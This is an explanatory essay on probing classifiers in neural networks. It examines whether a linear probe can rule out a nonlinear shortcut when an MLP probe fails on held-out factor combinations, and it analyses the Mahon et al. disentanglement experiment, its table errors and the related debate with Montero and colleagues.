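# Using a Linear Probe to Rule Out a Nonlinear Shortcut in Probe Experiments

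## Why a failed probe has more than one explanation

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds about its input. Between input and output, the network turns a picture or a sentence into a long list of unlabeled numbers. To test whether those numbers carry a property such as the shape of an object or the part of speech of a word, an experimenter trains a small classifier to predict the property from the numbers alone. If the classifier predicts well on fresh data, the numbers contain information about the property. If it predicts badly, there are several possible explanations, and only some of them concern the network.

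### Representations, encoders and probes

The list of numbers, called the representation, is the vector *h* of internal activations that a network produces for one input. The encoder is the network, or the part of it, that turns the input into *h*, and the small classifier is called the probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method and its weaknesses, Belinkov stresses that training happens in two separate stages. Researchers first train the network on its own task. They then freeze the encoder's weights and train the probe on pairs of representation and label, so the probe can use only what *h* already contains.

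Probes differ in the rules they can express. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether an object is a circle, computes one score,

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

and answers "circle" when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Where there are more than two classes, the probe computes one such score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write this as softmax(Ah + b), where each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one class. The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. Its formula, with the constants left out, is

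softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)),

where g replaces every negative number by zero.

The function g makes an MLP behave differently from a linear probe. In a linear probe, raising one coordinate by one unit changes the score by the same amount whatever the values of the other coordinates. In an MLP, a hidden unit stays at zero until its weighted sum becomes positive, so the effect of one coordinate can depend on the values of others. Yellowness can therefore affect an MLP's score for one kind of object and not for another, which is impossible in a linear probe on the same coordinates.

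### The yellow circle

Suppose a set of pictures varies in colour and shape. An experimenter trains a probe for shape on blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, then tests it on yellow circles. Yellow circles are a held-out combination, because the probe was trained on yellow shapes and on circles, but never on yellow circles. The example comes from *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023), which used tests of this kind to study whether encoders keep factors like colour and shape separate.

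In the training pictures, colour partly predicts shape. Blue objects may be squares or circles, but yellow objects are always squares. This correlation is spurious because it does not hold in the test data, where every yellow object is a circle. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a causal definition, in which a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

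Shortcuts are hard to notice because they work so well on familiar data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their appearance. A random split of the original pictures into training and test sets would not have revealed the problem, since both sets would have had the same arrangement. Position in this example can also illustrate a nonlinear shortcut. If a representation encoded position as a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, no weighted sum of the two could separate one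 pair of opposite corners from the other, but an MLP could do it easily.

Whether a shortcut can explain a probe's failure depends on how "shortcut" is defined. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that do well on data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. By that definition, any probe that does well in training and fails on yellow circles has used a shortcut, whatever the reason, so calling it a shortcut doesn't explain why it failed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) quotes a narrower definition from a review by Steinmann and colleagues, in which a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Because this definition specifies a cause, a shortcut in this sense is one of several possible explanations for the failure.

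If the probe calls the yellow circles squares, one explanation is that it learned "yellow, therefore not circle". In that case, the representation may still encode shape in a usable form that a probe with better training data would have read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe can use an unrelated feature even in favourable conditions, where the encoder is frozen and the concept has its own coordinates, which alone separate the classes without error. If another feature agrees with the label on the examples nearest the decision boundary, a probe that maximises the gap between the classes will give that feature some weight, because doing so widens the gap. A probe can give colour some weight and still classify yellow circles correctly, but the proof shows that we can't assume a probe will ignore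 colour whenever shape is fully readable.

The other explanation is that the representation does not carry shape in a form that still works for the new combination. In the extreme case, shape is missing entirely, which is fairly easy to check. The experimenter can keep the same frozen encoder, split the full set of pictures at random so that yellow circles appear in both the training and test sets, and train a new probe. If that probe classifies the shapes correctly, shape is somewhere in the representation. But the encoder may still mark a circle through one pattern of coordinates when the object is blue and a different pattern when it is yellow. A probe trained only on blue circles could not have learned the yellow pattern, so it would fail on yellow circles even without using a shortcut.

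Both explanations predict a low score on yellow circles, so the score alone is not enough to tell which is correct. As a control, the experimenter trains a linear probe on the same representation with the same training data and tests it on the same held-out combination. If the linear probe also fails, the argument goes, then the cause was not a shortcut that only a nonlinear probe could learn.

The argument rests on two unstated assumptions. A linear probe must be unable to use the suspected shortcut, and the probe must be able to succeed once that shortcut is gone. If the linear probe would have failed anyway, its failure is not evidence about why the MLP failed.

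The condition about reach matters because linear probes learn shortcuts too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined linear probes meant to detect whether a language model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, and found that they followed the layout of benchmark questions. The paper does not conclude that the model lacks the distinction. Probes trained on data in which layout and context were no longer correlated stopped depending on the layout, which suggests that the training data was the main cause.

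### Controls against success that comes too easily

Using a second probe to explain a failure is unusual. Most controls in the probing literature instead address the concern that a probe succeeds for reasons that have little to do with the representation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that if a probe can approximate any function, its own expressive power can produce a positive result.

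Hewitt and Liang built the best-known control of this kind. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, and part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe must assign each word one of 45 tags. Their control task randomly assigns one of the same tags to each word in the vocabulary, regardless of grammar, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can then succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a high value suggests that the probe's success depends more on the representation than on memorisation.

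| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. On random tags, the large MLP scores more than 20 points higher than the linear probe, so its 0.1-point lead on real tags is poor evidence that it found more information in the representation. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task and restores much of the selectivity.

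Selectivity does not explain a failure, because it is a way of discounting a good score and the probe scores badly on yellow circles. Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise arbitrary rules, which makes a complicated shortcut more plausible, but it does not show that this probe learned one. High selectivity does not rule out a shortcut either, because a rule about colour may need only a single weight and almost no memorisation. Hewitt and Liang also point out that a word missing from the training data has no learnable random tag, so the probe can only guess on such words. If combinations of colour and shape were given random labels, the probe would likewise have no way to learn the label for the yellow circle and would be certain to fail on it.

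In the same paper, Hewitt and Liang trained ten MLPs and ten linear probes and inspected their errors by hand. The MLPs often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect, but did not test, that the MLP picked up one marker for plural endings and another for proper nouns, and combined them into a rule that fails on company names. A nonlinear shortcut should produce this pattern, in which the MLP fails where the linear probe succeeds, and the linear control is meant to detect that difference.

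The other controls in Belinkov's survey also mostly guard against misleadingly high scores. Researchers compare a probe with one that always guesses the most common class or with a probe on an untrained network, or they measure how complex a probe must be to reach its accuracy. Current practice has the same emphasis. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) runs what it calls "the three controls the probing literature demands", and one of them shows that the average failure of five other models predicts a model's failures better than a probe on that model's own activations does. This usefully weakens a positive result. Some studies set an upper bound, such as human accuracy on the same task, which helps researchers judge how low a low score is but doesn't identify the cause.

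### What a negative result is worth

Early probing papers readily took a probe's failure to mean that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes one from 2018 in which "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The usual view is now more careful. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sums it up as "a negative result is weak evidence of absence". A linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the place where the experimenter looked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise gives two possible explanations for low accuracy, that the information is missing or that the probe is not expressive enough.

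A linear probe can also fail because of the choice of labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes the case of OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when researchers asked it to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The board was therefore linearly readable, but with labels that the first experimenters had not tried.

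In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may still find the way when the child gets stuck. The failure of one probe is therefore "poor evidence" that the information is absent, so Yetman recommends trying many different probes. If all of them fail, that is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" of absence, which later findings can still overturn.

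This is a reasonable general rule, but it supports the linear control less than it may seem to. A linear probe and an MLP are only two probes. More importantly, many failures are strong evidence only when they do not share a cause, and in the yellow-circle test both probes learn from the same three combinations. If the gap in the training data causes one to fail, it can cause the other to fail too, and a tenth probe trained on the same data would add little evidence.

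Even failures of rather different methods can mislead. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a study by Nadaf in which two techniques for translating activations into words and a two-layer probe all failed to read a language model's answer. In 5 of 72 pairings of task and model, Nadaf could still steer the output with a function vector, a direction in the activations that makes the model carry out a particular task. These cases are few, but they are reason enough to keep Yetman's rule defeasible.

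A probe may also fail because its training went wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried to read from a language model's activations which candidate answer it was about to mention. In one setting, a probe's training error was higher at the end of training than at the start. They discarded the statistics for that setting because "a probe that does not train is not a null". This explanation is the easiest to check, since the problem is visible in the training curve without any held-out examples.

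Han and colleagues also used a control that does address failure. In another experiment, their probe predicted the model's final answer with 22.1% accuracy, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. To test whether the probe could detect an answer signal at all, they planted the correct answer in the activations as an artificial signal and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose to 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe could therefore detect quite a faint signal of the planted kind, but Han and colleagues note that the model may encode the answer differently.

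*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* makes less cautious claims in its 2026 study of Cloe, a model whose weights are limited to three values.

The linear probe scored 26.19% on four-way exam questions for Cloe, against 43.76% for the model Cloe was derived from, and the paper takes this to mean that the knowledge is "substantially absent" from Cloe's representation. The same probe had first read a linearly encoded answer without error in a test on synthetic data. That test rules out a broken probe, but the knowledge may still survive in a form no linear probe can read.

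To test the yellow circle case, the experimenter could plant a clear shape signal in every representation, the same for blue and yellow objects, and retrain the probe on the three familiar combinations. If the probe still called yellow circles squares, the representation could no longer explain the error, because the probe would have followed colour even though a readable shape signal was present.

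## The experiment that used a linear probe as the control

Mahon and colleagues used the linear control in the 2023 paper that supplied the yellow-circle example. Their encoders were small autoencoders trained on pictures of simple objects, so the results don't cover today's large pretrained models. The control was a side check in a study of disentangled representations, in which each factor, such as shape or size, has its own coordinates.

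An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short vector, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the picture from that vector. Most of the models in the study were variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. Several variants add a training penalty meant to push the factors into separate coordinates.

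The paper uses a short probability argument to justify testing new combinations. Let x be "yellow" and y be "circle". In the training data, p(x) > 0 and p(y) > 0, but p(x, y) = 0 because no yellow circle appears. A model that has learned the joint distribution of colour and shape will give yellow circles a probability near zero, while a model that has learned the two distributions separately will give them a probability of q(x)q(y), which is above zero. A yellow circle should therefore be no harder to read from a disentangled representation than a blue circle.

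### Procedure

The test had five steps:

1. Pick a value for each of two factors at random, such as one size and one shape.
2. Put every image with both values in the test set and all other images in the training set.
3. Train the autoencoder on the training set.
4. Use its encoder to turn all the images into representations.
5. Train an MLP to predict the factors from the training representations, and test it on the held-out combination.

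Mahon and colleagues then repeated the last step with a linear probe. The MLP probe had one hidden layer of 256 units, and both probes trained for 75 passes through the data with the same optimiser.

The experiment used three standard image collections. dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of flat figures that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. 3dshapes has 480,000 images of a solid object in a room, with varying colours, size, shape and camera angle. MPI3D has 103,680 images of an object at the end of a robot arm. The held-out combination always paired a size with a shape. The published scores are averages over five such pairs for dSprites, eight for 3dshapes and six for MPI3D.

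The encoders came from β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, WeakDE and two versions of PartedVAE, one unsupervised and one semi-supervised. A seventh model, MTD, was fully supervised, but the paper gives no linear-probe result for it.

To allow for lucky guesses, the paper adjusts each accuracy *a* by the accuracy *r* expected from chance:

max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)).

A score of 0 means chance accuracy or worse, and 1 means no errors. 3dshapes has eight sizes and four shapes, so a random guess at both is right 1 time in 32, or 3.125% of the time. With the β-VAE encoder, the MLP named both factors correctly on 17.41% of held-out images. The adjusted score is (0.1741 − 0.03125)/(1 − 0.03125) = 0.1475, which the paper reports as 14.75.

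### The argument for the control

The MLPs did badly on new combinations, and the paper blames the representations. It also considers the possibility that the MLP was at fault. Its answer can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An MLP trained without yellow circles might learn the exclusion itself ("yellow, therefore not circle"), even if the representation keeps colour and shape apart.
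2. This rule is nonlinear, so a linear probe cannot learn it.
3. If the rule were the cause of the MLP's failure, a linear probe would do better than the MLP.
4. The linear probe does worse.

Therefore the rule is not the cause of the MLP's failure.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the paper does not prove that the rule is nonlinear, and a linear probe can outperform the MLP only if it can decode size and shape from these representations.

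Mahon and colleagues thought the exclusion rule was unlikely to matter much anyway, because it would be highly nonlinear and would apply to only a small subset of the images. The small size of the subset is not very reassuring, because every image in the test set has the rare combination that the rule covers, even though the rule has little effect on training accuracy.

### What the probes scored

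The clearest results are the scores for naming both size and shape on 3dshapes.

| Encoder | MLP, held-out combination | Linear probe, held-out combination | MLP, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 14.75 | 0.00 | 99.85 |
| β-TCVAE | 17.73 | 0.77 | 99.89 |
| FactorVAE | 6.36 | 0.00 | 98.09 |
| PartedVAE | 18.52 | 6.61 | 96.24 |
| PartedVAE, semi-supervised | 30.33 | 0.00 | 88.93 |
| WeakDE | 7.83 | 0.00 | 99.81 |

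The other two collections, dSprites and MPI3D, were harder. No MLP scored above 0.86 for both factors on dSprites or above 2.34 on MPI3D, and the linear probe's best score on either was 0.31. Even with full labels, MTD scored zero for both factors on all three collections.

The random-split figures in the paper's main table match the MLP's average accuracy over all the factors, including colour and camera angle, though the table suggests they are its accuracy on size and shape together. This makes almost no difference for the β-VAE on 3dshapes, where the appendix gives an average joint accuracy of 99.87%. On dSprites, the table gives 89.44% for the same encoder, while the joint accuracy in the appendix averages 98.7%. The contrast between familiar and new combinations is therefore real, and on dSprites it is larger than the main table shows.

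### The rows that seem to go the other way

On 3dshapes, the linear probe appears to score much higher than the MLP for size alone. The paper reports 84.20 for the linear probe and 19.11 for the MLP with PartedVAE, 40.40 and 7.83 with WeakDE, and 33.80 and 6.36 with FactorVAE.

Taken at face value, these rows are what a shortcut in the MLP would produce. The linear probe's success would mean that the encoder still represents the factor in a form that a weighted sum can recover. An MLP can also compute a weighted sum, so the representation could not explain the MLP's failure. The most likely cause would be a rule that the MLP had learned and the linear probe had not, and the claim that the linear probe does worse would be false for these encoders.

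The detailed results in the paper's appendix show that each row compares accuracies on different things. The MLP's score in the size column is its accuracy on size and shape together. The linear probe's score is its accuracy on shape alone, because the main table swaps the labels for size and shape. The next table lists the printed scores beside the average shape accuracies from the appendix, before any adjustment for chance.

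| Encoder | Printed as size: MLP | Printed as size: linear | Shape accuracy: MLP (%) | Shape accuracy: linear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartedVAE | 19.11 | 84.20 | 95.2 | 87.4 |
| WeakDE | 7.83 | 40.40 | 96.1 | 43.5 |
| FactorVAE | 6.36 | 33.80 | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| PartedVAE, semi-supervised | 30.33 | 33.40 | 79.2 | 36.6 |

The appendix has its own labelling error, which swaps shape and object colour in the held-out results for 3dshapes. The error is visible in the joint accuracies, because a probe cannot get both size and shape right more often than it gets shape right. For one combination with PartedVAE, the linear probe's joint accuracy is 55.72%, but its accuracy in the "shape" column is 0.00%. The "object colour" column, which lists 97.07%, must be the one for shape.

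Once these errors are corrected, the MLP scores higher on average for every encoder, on size as well as shape. The errors do not affect the joint scores, which are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion.

For some individual combinations, the linear probe was still more accurate than the MLP. Across six encoders and eight combinations, it had the higher shape accuracy on 3dshapes in nine of 48 comparisons. Several of the margins are tiny, but for one combination with the β-VAE encoder, the linear probe named the shape correctly 41.6% of the time and the MLP only 15.8%. For another, with β-TCVAE, the figures were 76.2% and 49.2%. A nonlinear shortcut in the MLP could explain these cases, but so could chance differences between runs, since each case seems to come from a single training run. The averages hide such cases, which are a reason not to apply the control's overall result to every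 combination.

### How much the linear probe could read on familiar data

The paper's random splits show how accurately a linear probe can predict the factors when nothing in the training data is misleading. On dSprites with the β-VAE encoder, the linear probe averaged 46.2% accuracy across all factors, and the MLP averaged 89.4%. On MPI3D, they averaged 51.3% and 91.3%.

The linear probe's stronger result on 3dshapes, an average of 79.0% against 99.8%, overstates its accuracy on the two factors that matter in the held-out test. With the β-VAE encoder, the probe reads the colours of the floor, walls and object almost without error, but these colours play no part in the test. The appendix gives much lower accuracies for the two factors that do.

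| β-VAE encoder, random split | Both size and shape correct: MLP (%) | Both size and shape correct: linear (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 98.7 | 19.9 | 5.6 |
| 3dshapes | 99.9 | 23.4 | 3.1 |

The linear probe therefore gets about four in five images wrong even when the combination is familiar, so its score of zero on the held-out combination is a fall from roughly 20%, not from nearly 100%. Even if the MLP had failed entirely because of a nonlinear shortcut, and the linear probe were completely immune to it, the linear probe would still have scored poorly on dSprites. The paper's expectation that it would do better than the MLP has little support here.

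Mahon and colleagues interpret the same gap as evidence that the encoders store factors in a nonlinear form spread over many coordinates. This is reasonable and supports their case that the representations are entangled. But the more nonlinear the encoding is, the less we can learn about the MLP from a linear probe's failure. The control would be more convincing for PartedVAE's encoding of shape on 3dshapes, which the linear probe reads well, but there the MLP also does well on new combinations, so there is hardly any failure to explain.

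### What clipping at zero hides

The chance adjustment turns every negative score into zero, so a probe that guesses at random gets the same score as one that is almost always wrong. The difference matters because a probe that has learned the exclusion should do worse than chance. If it has learned "yellow, therefore not circle" perfectly, it will get every yellow circle wrong.

The appendix shows that many of the zeros were below-chance scores. On dSprites with the β-VAE encoder, the MLP still classified the shape of held-out images correctly 94.9% of the time, but its size accuracy was 4.2%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six sizes. The MLP could have learned to rule out sizes based on shape, but it had clearly not learned to rule out shapes based on size.

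The linear probe scored below chance on both factors. It named the shape correctly 4.2% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing among three shapes. Its adjusted score for shape would be about −44, but the paper's method clips it to 0. A probe that was unaffected by the exclusion and guessing at random would be unlikely to score this far below chance.

Still, a below-chance score does not prove that a probe has learned the exclusion. All the images in a given test set share one size and one shape, so a probe that gives the same answer for every image scores either 0% or 100%. Removing a combination also makes the held-out shape slightly rarer in training. dSprites has 18 pairs of size and shape, and with one removed, the held-out shape appears in 5 of the remaining 17 and each of the others in 6. A probe that could extract no information about shape would do best in training by always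 predicting one of the more common shapes, and it would score 0% on the test.

The experimenter can tell these cases apart by looking at the probe's answers on familiar images. A probe that does not use the picture will not recognise the shape at any size, while one that has learned the exclusion will recognise it at every size except the held-out one. The published accuracies are not enough to tell which case occurred, because they do not include each probe's wrong answers.

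### The encoder had not seen the combination either

In the yellow-circle test described so far, the encoder is fixed and only the probe's training data excludes yellow circles. In this experiment, the autoencoder's training data also excluded the held-out combination. The autoencoder may therefore give an unfamiliar image an unsuitable representation, and a probe may fail on that image even if it learned a good rule.

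The random split does not remove this difficulty, because Mahon and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for it on data that included every combination. So when accuracy rises from 14.75 to 99.85, both the encoder and the probe have seen the combination. To separate their effects, the experimenter would have to keep the encoder that had never seen the combination and retrain only the probe.

Testing the encoder on unfamiliar combinations made sense for the paper's purpose, which was to find out whether encoders generalise. But a low score on this test doesn't by itself show that the representation is entangled. An encoder could keep size and shape in separate coordinates for every familiar image and still put a new combination in the wrong place.

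### The dispute with Montero and colleagues

Other researchers had already found encoders that behave this way while debating whether disentanglement helps networks handle new combinations of factors. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained three classes of VAE on dSprites and 3dshapes with some combinations left out, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images. The models succeeded when the training data lacked only one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses in one corner at certain angles, but failed when it lacked a whole range, such as every square on the right-hand side. More disentangled models did no better. Even a decoder that received the true factor values, perfectly separated, could not generate the missing combinations.

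Mahon and colleagues objected that reconstruction tests the decoder as well as the encoder. A decoder may fail to draw a yellow circle that the encoder has represented correctly. They also objected that comparing pixels is a poor way to measure whether a picture is right. They argued that earlier work on new combinations had examined only what decoders produce. Their own test replaces the decoder with a probe.

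Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the representations themselves in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They trained highly disentangled models, with alignment scores typically above 0.95 out of 1, and compared where the encoder put familiar and held-out combinations of factor values. For squares on the right of dSprites images, the encoder shifted the representations towards combinations it had seen in training. The problem remained when they removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the factor values directly.

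The same study found that models could handle a new pairing of floor colour and wall colour, since each affects a different part of the picture. They failed when two factors jointly determined the same pixels, as shape and position do. Size and shape also determine the same pixels, so Montero and colleagues would expect the encoder to fail on the pair chosen in the 2023 experiment. Their result is better evidence than the linear control that the encoders at least partly caused the failures.

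The two groups still disagreed about disentanglement. Mahon and colleagues compared ten disentanglement scores with accuracy on new combinations and found positive correlations for all ten, from 0.106 to 0.850 across the three collections. The highest correlation was for their own metric, single-neuron classification, which measures how well a single coordinate predicts each factor. They took these results to contradict the other group's finding of no relationship.

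The correlations are based on only 18 data points across the three collections, and accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D is hardly ever above chance. On 3dshapes alone, the correlation for single-neuron classification is 0.849, but this comes from six points and depends heavily on one encoder. Without the semi-supervised PartedVAE, which is the most disentangled by this metric and the most accurate on new combinations, the correlation falls to about 0.45. The abstract of the 2024 journal version is a little more guarded than the 2023 abstract and describes performance as correlated "to varying degrees" with most of the metrics.

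Later results are also mixed. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers on images in which each shape came in only two colours, and found that the more disentangled models did better on unseen pairings. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Abbasi and colleagues found a similar relationship in CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text. But *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant, in VAEs trained on written letters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the question open, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as unclear and identifies interacting factors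 as the hard case.

The two groups' findings conflict less than their claims do. Disentanglement could improve performance somewhat among the rather entangled encoders of the 2023 study and still not be enough for the highly disentangled ones of the 2022 study. More importantly for the linear control, both experiments show that an encoder can fail on a new combination, so a probe's failure there need not be due to a shortcut.

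### Four explanations and their predictions

The control is meant to distinguish a nonlinear shortcut from other explanations. The table below shows the results expected under each of four explanations if it were the only problem. The last column covers the test missing from the study, a random split with the same encoder.

If the MLP learns a nonlinear shortcut and the factor is not linearly readable, both probes will fail, even though the shortcut alone causes the MLP's failure. The β-VAE results on dSprites, where the linear probe could read little, are consistent with this, but also with an encoder that misplaces new combinations.

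Success on a random split would not guarantee that a probe can generalise either. *Beyond Decodability* found that networks trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can decode, but lack the additive structure needed to generalise to new combinations. In such a network, a probe could fail on the held-out combination without using a shortcut, then succeed once it was trained on examples of it. A linear shortcut would produce the same results in the table.

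| Explanation | MLP on held-out combination | Linear probe on held-out combination | New probes on a random split, same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear shortcut | Fails | Succeeds | Both succeed |
| Linear shortcut | Fails if it learns the same rule | Fails | Both succeed |
| Information absent for that combination | Fails | Fails | Both still fail on that combination |
| Information present but not linearly readable | Succeeds | Fails | MLP succeeds, linear probe fails |

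## What a linear probe can learn when a combination is missing

In the simplest representations, a linear probe can learn the rule "yellow, therefore not circle", contrary to Mahon and colleagues' claim that the rule is nonlinear. A probe that has learned it accepts blue circles and rejects everything else, so it computes "circle and not yellow". A weighted sum that adds 1 for a circle, subtracts 1 for yellow and always subtracts 0.5 is above zero only for blue circles. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) sort logical rules by whether a model can build them by adding up separate contributions. It can build AND and OR this way, but not "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

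Whether a linear probe learns the exclusion depends on how the representation combines colour and shape (the code) and on how the experimenter trains the probe.

### The additive identity

The easiest code to analyse is an additive one. Colour contributes one vector, shape contributes another, and the representation is their sum:

h(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape).

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, study codes of this form under the name "linearly factored". A disentangled representation with one coordinate per factor is a special case. In any additive code,

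h(yellow circle) = h(blue circle) + h(yellow square) − h(blue square),

because the vectors for blue and for square cancel on the right. A linear probe applies the same weights and the same constant to every representation, so its scores obey the same equation:

score(yellow circle) = score(blue circle) + score(yellow square) − score(blue square).

This identity holds for every linear probe on an additive code, whatever the training method. All three scores on the right belong to familiar pictures, so the answer for yellow circles is settled before the probe meets one. A probe with no training errors gives blue circles a score above zero and both kinds of square a score below zero. It will recognise the yellow circle only if

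score(blue circle) > score(blue square) − score(yellow square).

The right-hand side is how much a square's score falls when its color changes from blue to yellow. Perfect training accuracy doesn't limit this drop, since a yellow square's score can be arbitrarily far below zero.

The missing combination can itself lead the probe to give yellow squares lower scores. If the three remaining combinations are equally common, a third of the pictures are yellow, a third are circles and none are both. The covariance of "yellow" and "circle" is then 0 − 1/9, and each has a variance of 2/9, so their correlation is −0.5. The correlation is weaker in a larger grid. In dSprites, leaving out one of the 18 pairs of size and shape gives a correlation of about −0.24 between the held-out size and the held-out shape.

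Uselis and colleagues prove that in an additive code, observing two combinations for each value of each factor is enough for perfect generalisation to the rest. This is encouraging for large grids, but it does not cover the yellow circle, because yellow and circle each occur in only one training combination. With two colours and two shapes, seeing every value twice would mean seeing all four combinations.

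### Two neurons and two linear probes

A representation with two neurons shows how strongly a linear probe's result depends on its training. The colour neuron is −1.5 for blue and +1.5 for yellow. The shape neuron is −1 for a square and +1 for a circle. There is no noise, and shape is very easy to read.

A maximum-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Here the closest examples of different shapes are the blue circle and the blue square, which differ only in the shape neuron. The boundary lies halfway between them, and the probe's output does not depend on colour.

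A difference-of-means probe is simpler: its weights are the average representation of the circles minus that of the squares, and its boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages. The circles average (−1.5, 1), because all are blue. The squares average (0, −1), because half are blue and half are yellow. The weights are therefore −1.5 for colour and 2 for shape, with a constant of −1.125.

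| Picture | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Maximum-margin score | Difference-of-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.125 |
| Blue square | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.875 |
| Yellow square | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −5.375 |
| Yellow circle (held out) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.375 |

Both probes are linear and classify every training picture correctly. The maximum-margin probe also classifies the yellow circle correctly, but the difference-of-means probe classifies it as a square, as the identity predicts (3.125 − 5.375 + 0.875 = −1.375). So a linear probe can learn the exclusion even from a perfectly disentangled representation.

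The error depends on the scale of the colour neuron. If the neuron takes the values −a and +a, the difference-of-means score of the yellow circle is 2 − 1.5a², which is negative once a exceeds about 1.15. The probe keeps its perfect training accuracy until a reaches 2. Between those values, the experimenter could not detect the error from the training results.

Most experimenters instead run gradient descent on a logistic loss, which starts near one of these probes and slowly approaches the other. With circles labelled +1 and squares −1, the first step from zero weights moves the probe along the average of label times representation. In the two-neuron example, the scores after that step are proportional to 4.25 for the blue circle, −1.75 for the blue square, −6.25 for the yellow square and −0.25 for the yellow circle. The probe already classifies every training picture correctly but gets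 the held-out yellow circle wrong. With a step size of 0.1 this error disappears within ten steps, but it shows that training accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop.

Other evidence also suggests that "linear probe" is too broad a term to support a prediction. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compares linear probes on networks trained with partly wrong labels. One was an ordinary logistic regression, and another took its weights directly from the geometry of the classes. The logistic probe tended to level off at a lower accuracy on the true labels than the geometric probe. The paper's speculative explanation is that minimising the loss on wrong labels pulled the logistic probe away from the right ones. In the two-neuron example, however, the simplest geometric probe does worse, so neither kind is safe in general.

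### When the exclusion really is nonlinear

Mahon and colleagues' claim is correct for some codes. Suppose one neuron encodes size as −1 for small, 0 for medium and 1 for large, a second neuron encodes shape, and the experimenter holds out medium circles. Medium lies halfway between small and large, so a linear probe's score for a medium circle is the average of its scores for small and large circles. If both of those scores are above zero, the average is too. A linear probe therefore cannot accept small and large circles and reject medium ones, though an MLP can.

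Holding out large circles changes the result. The score

2 × shape − 2 × size − 1

is 3 for a small circle, 1 for a medium circle and −1 for a large one, and it is negative for every square. The probe makes no training errors and rejects the held-out combination. An extreme value is therefore within a linear probe's reach where a middle value is not.

Giving each value its own neuron removes even that protection. If one neuron is active only for medium objects, the probe can give it a negative weight without affecting the probe's output for small and large circles. The same applies when each colour has its own neuron.

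Whether a linear probe can learn the shortcut also depends on which property it predicts. The averaging argument rules out the shortcut for a shape probe, but Mahon and colleagues' probes also had to name the size. A probe for several classes computes one score per class, and it can lower the score for "medium" whenever the object is a circle. Suppose the score for "small" is minus the size neuron, the score for "large" is the size neuron, and the score for "medium" is 0.3 for squares and −0.3 for circles. This probe names the size of every training picture correctly and never calls a circle medium. A linear probe can therefore use the rule "circle, therefore not medium", even though "medium, therefore not circle" is nonlinear in this code.

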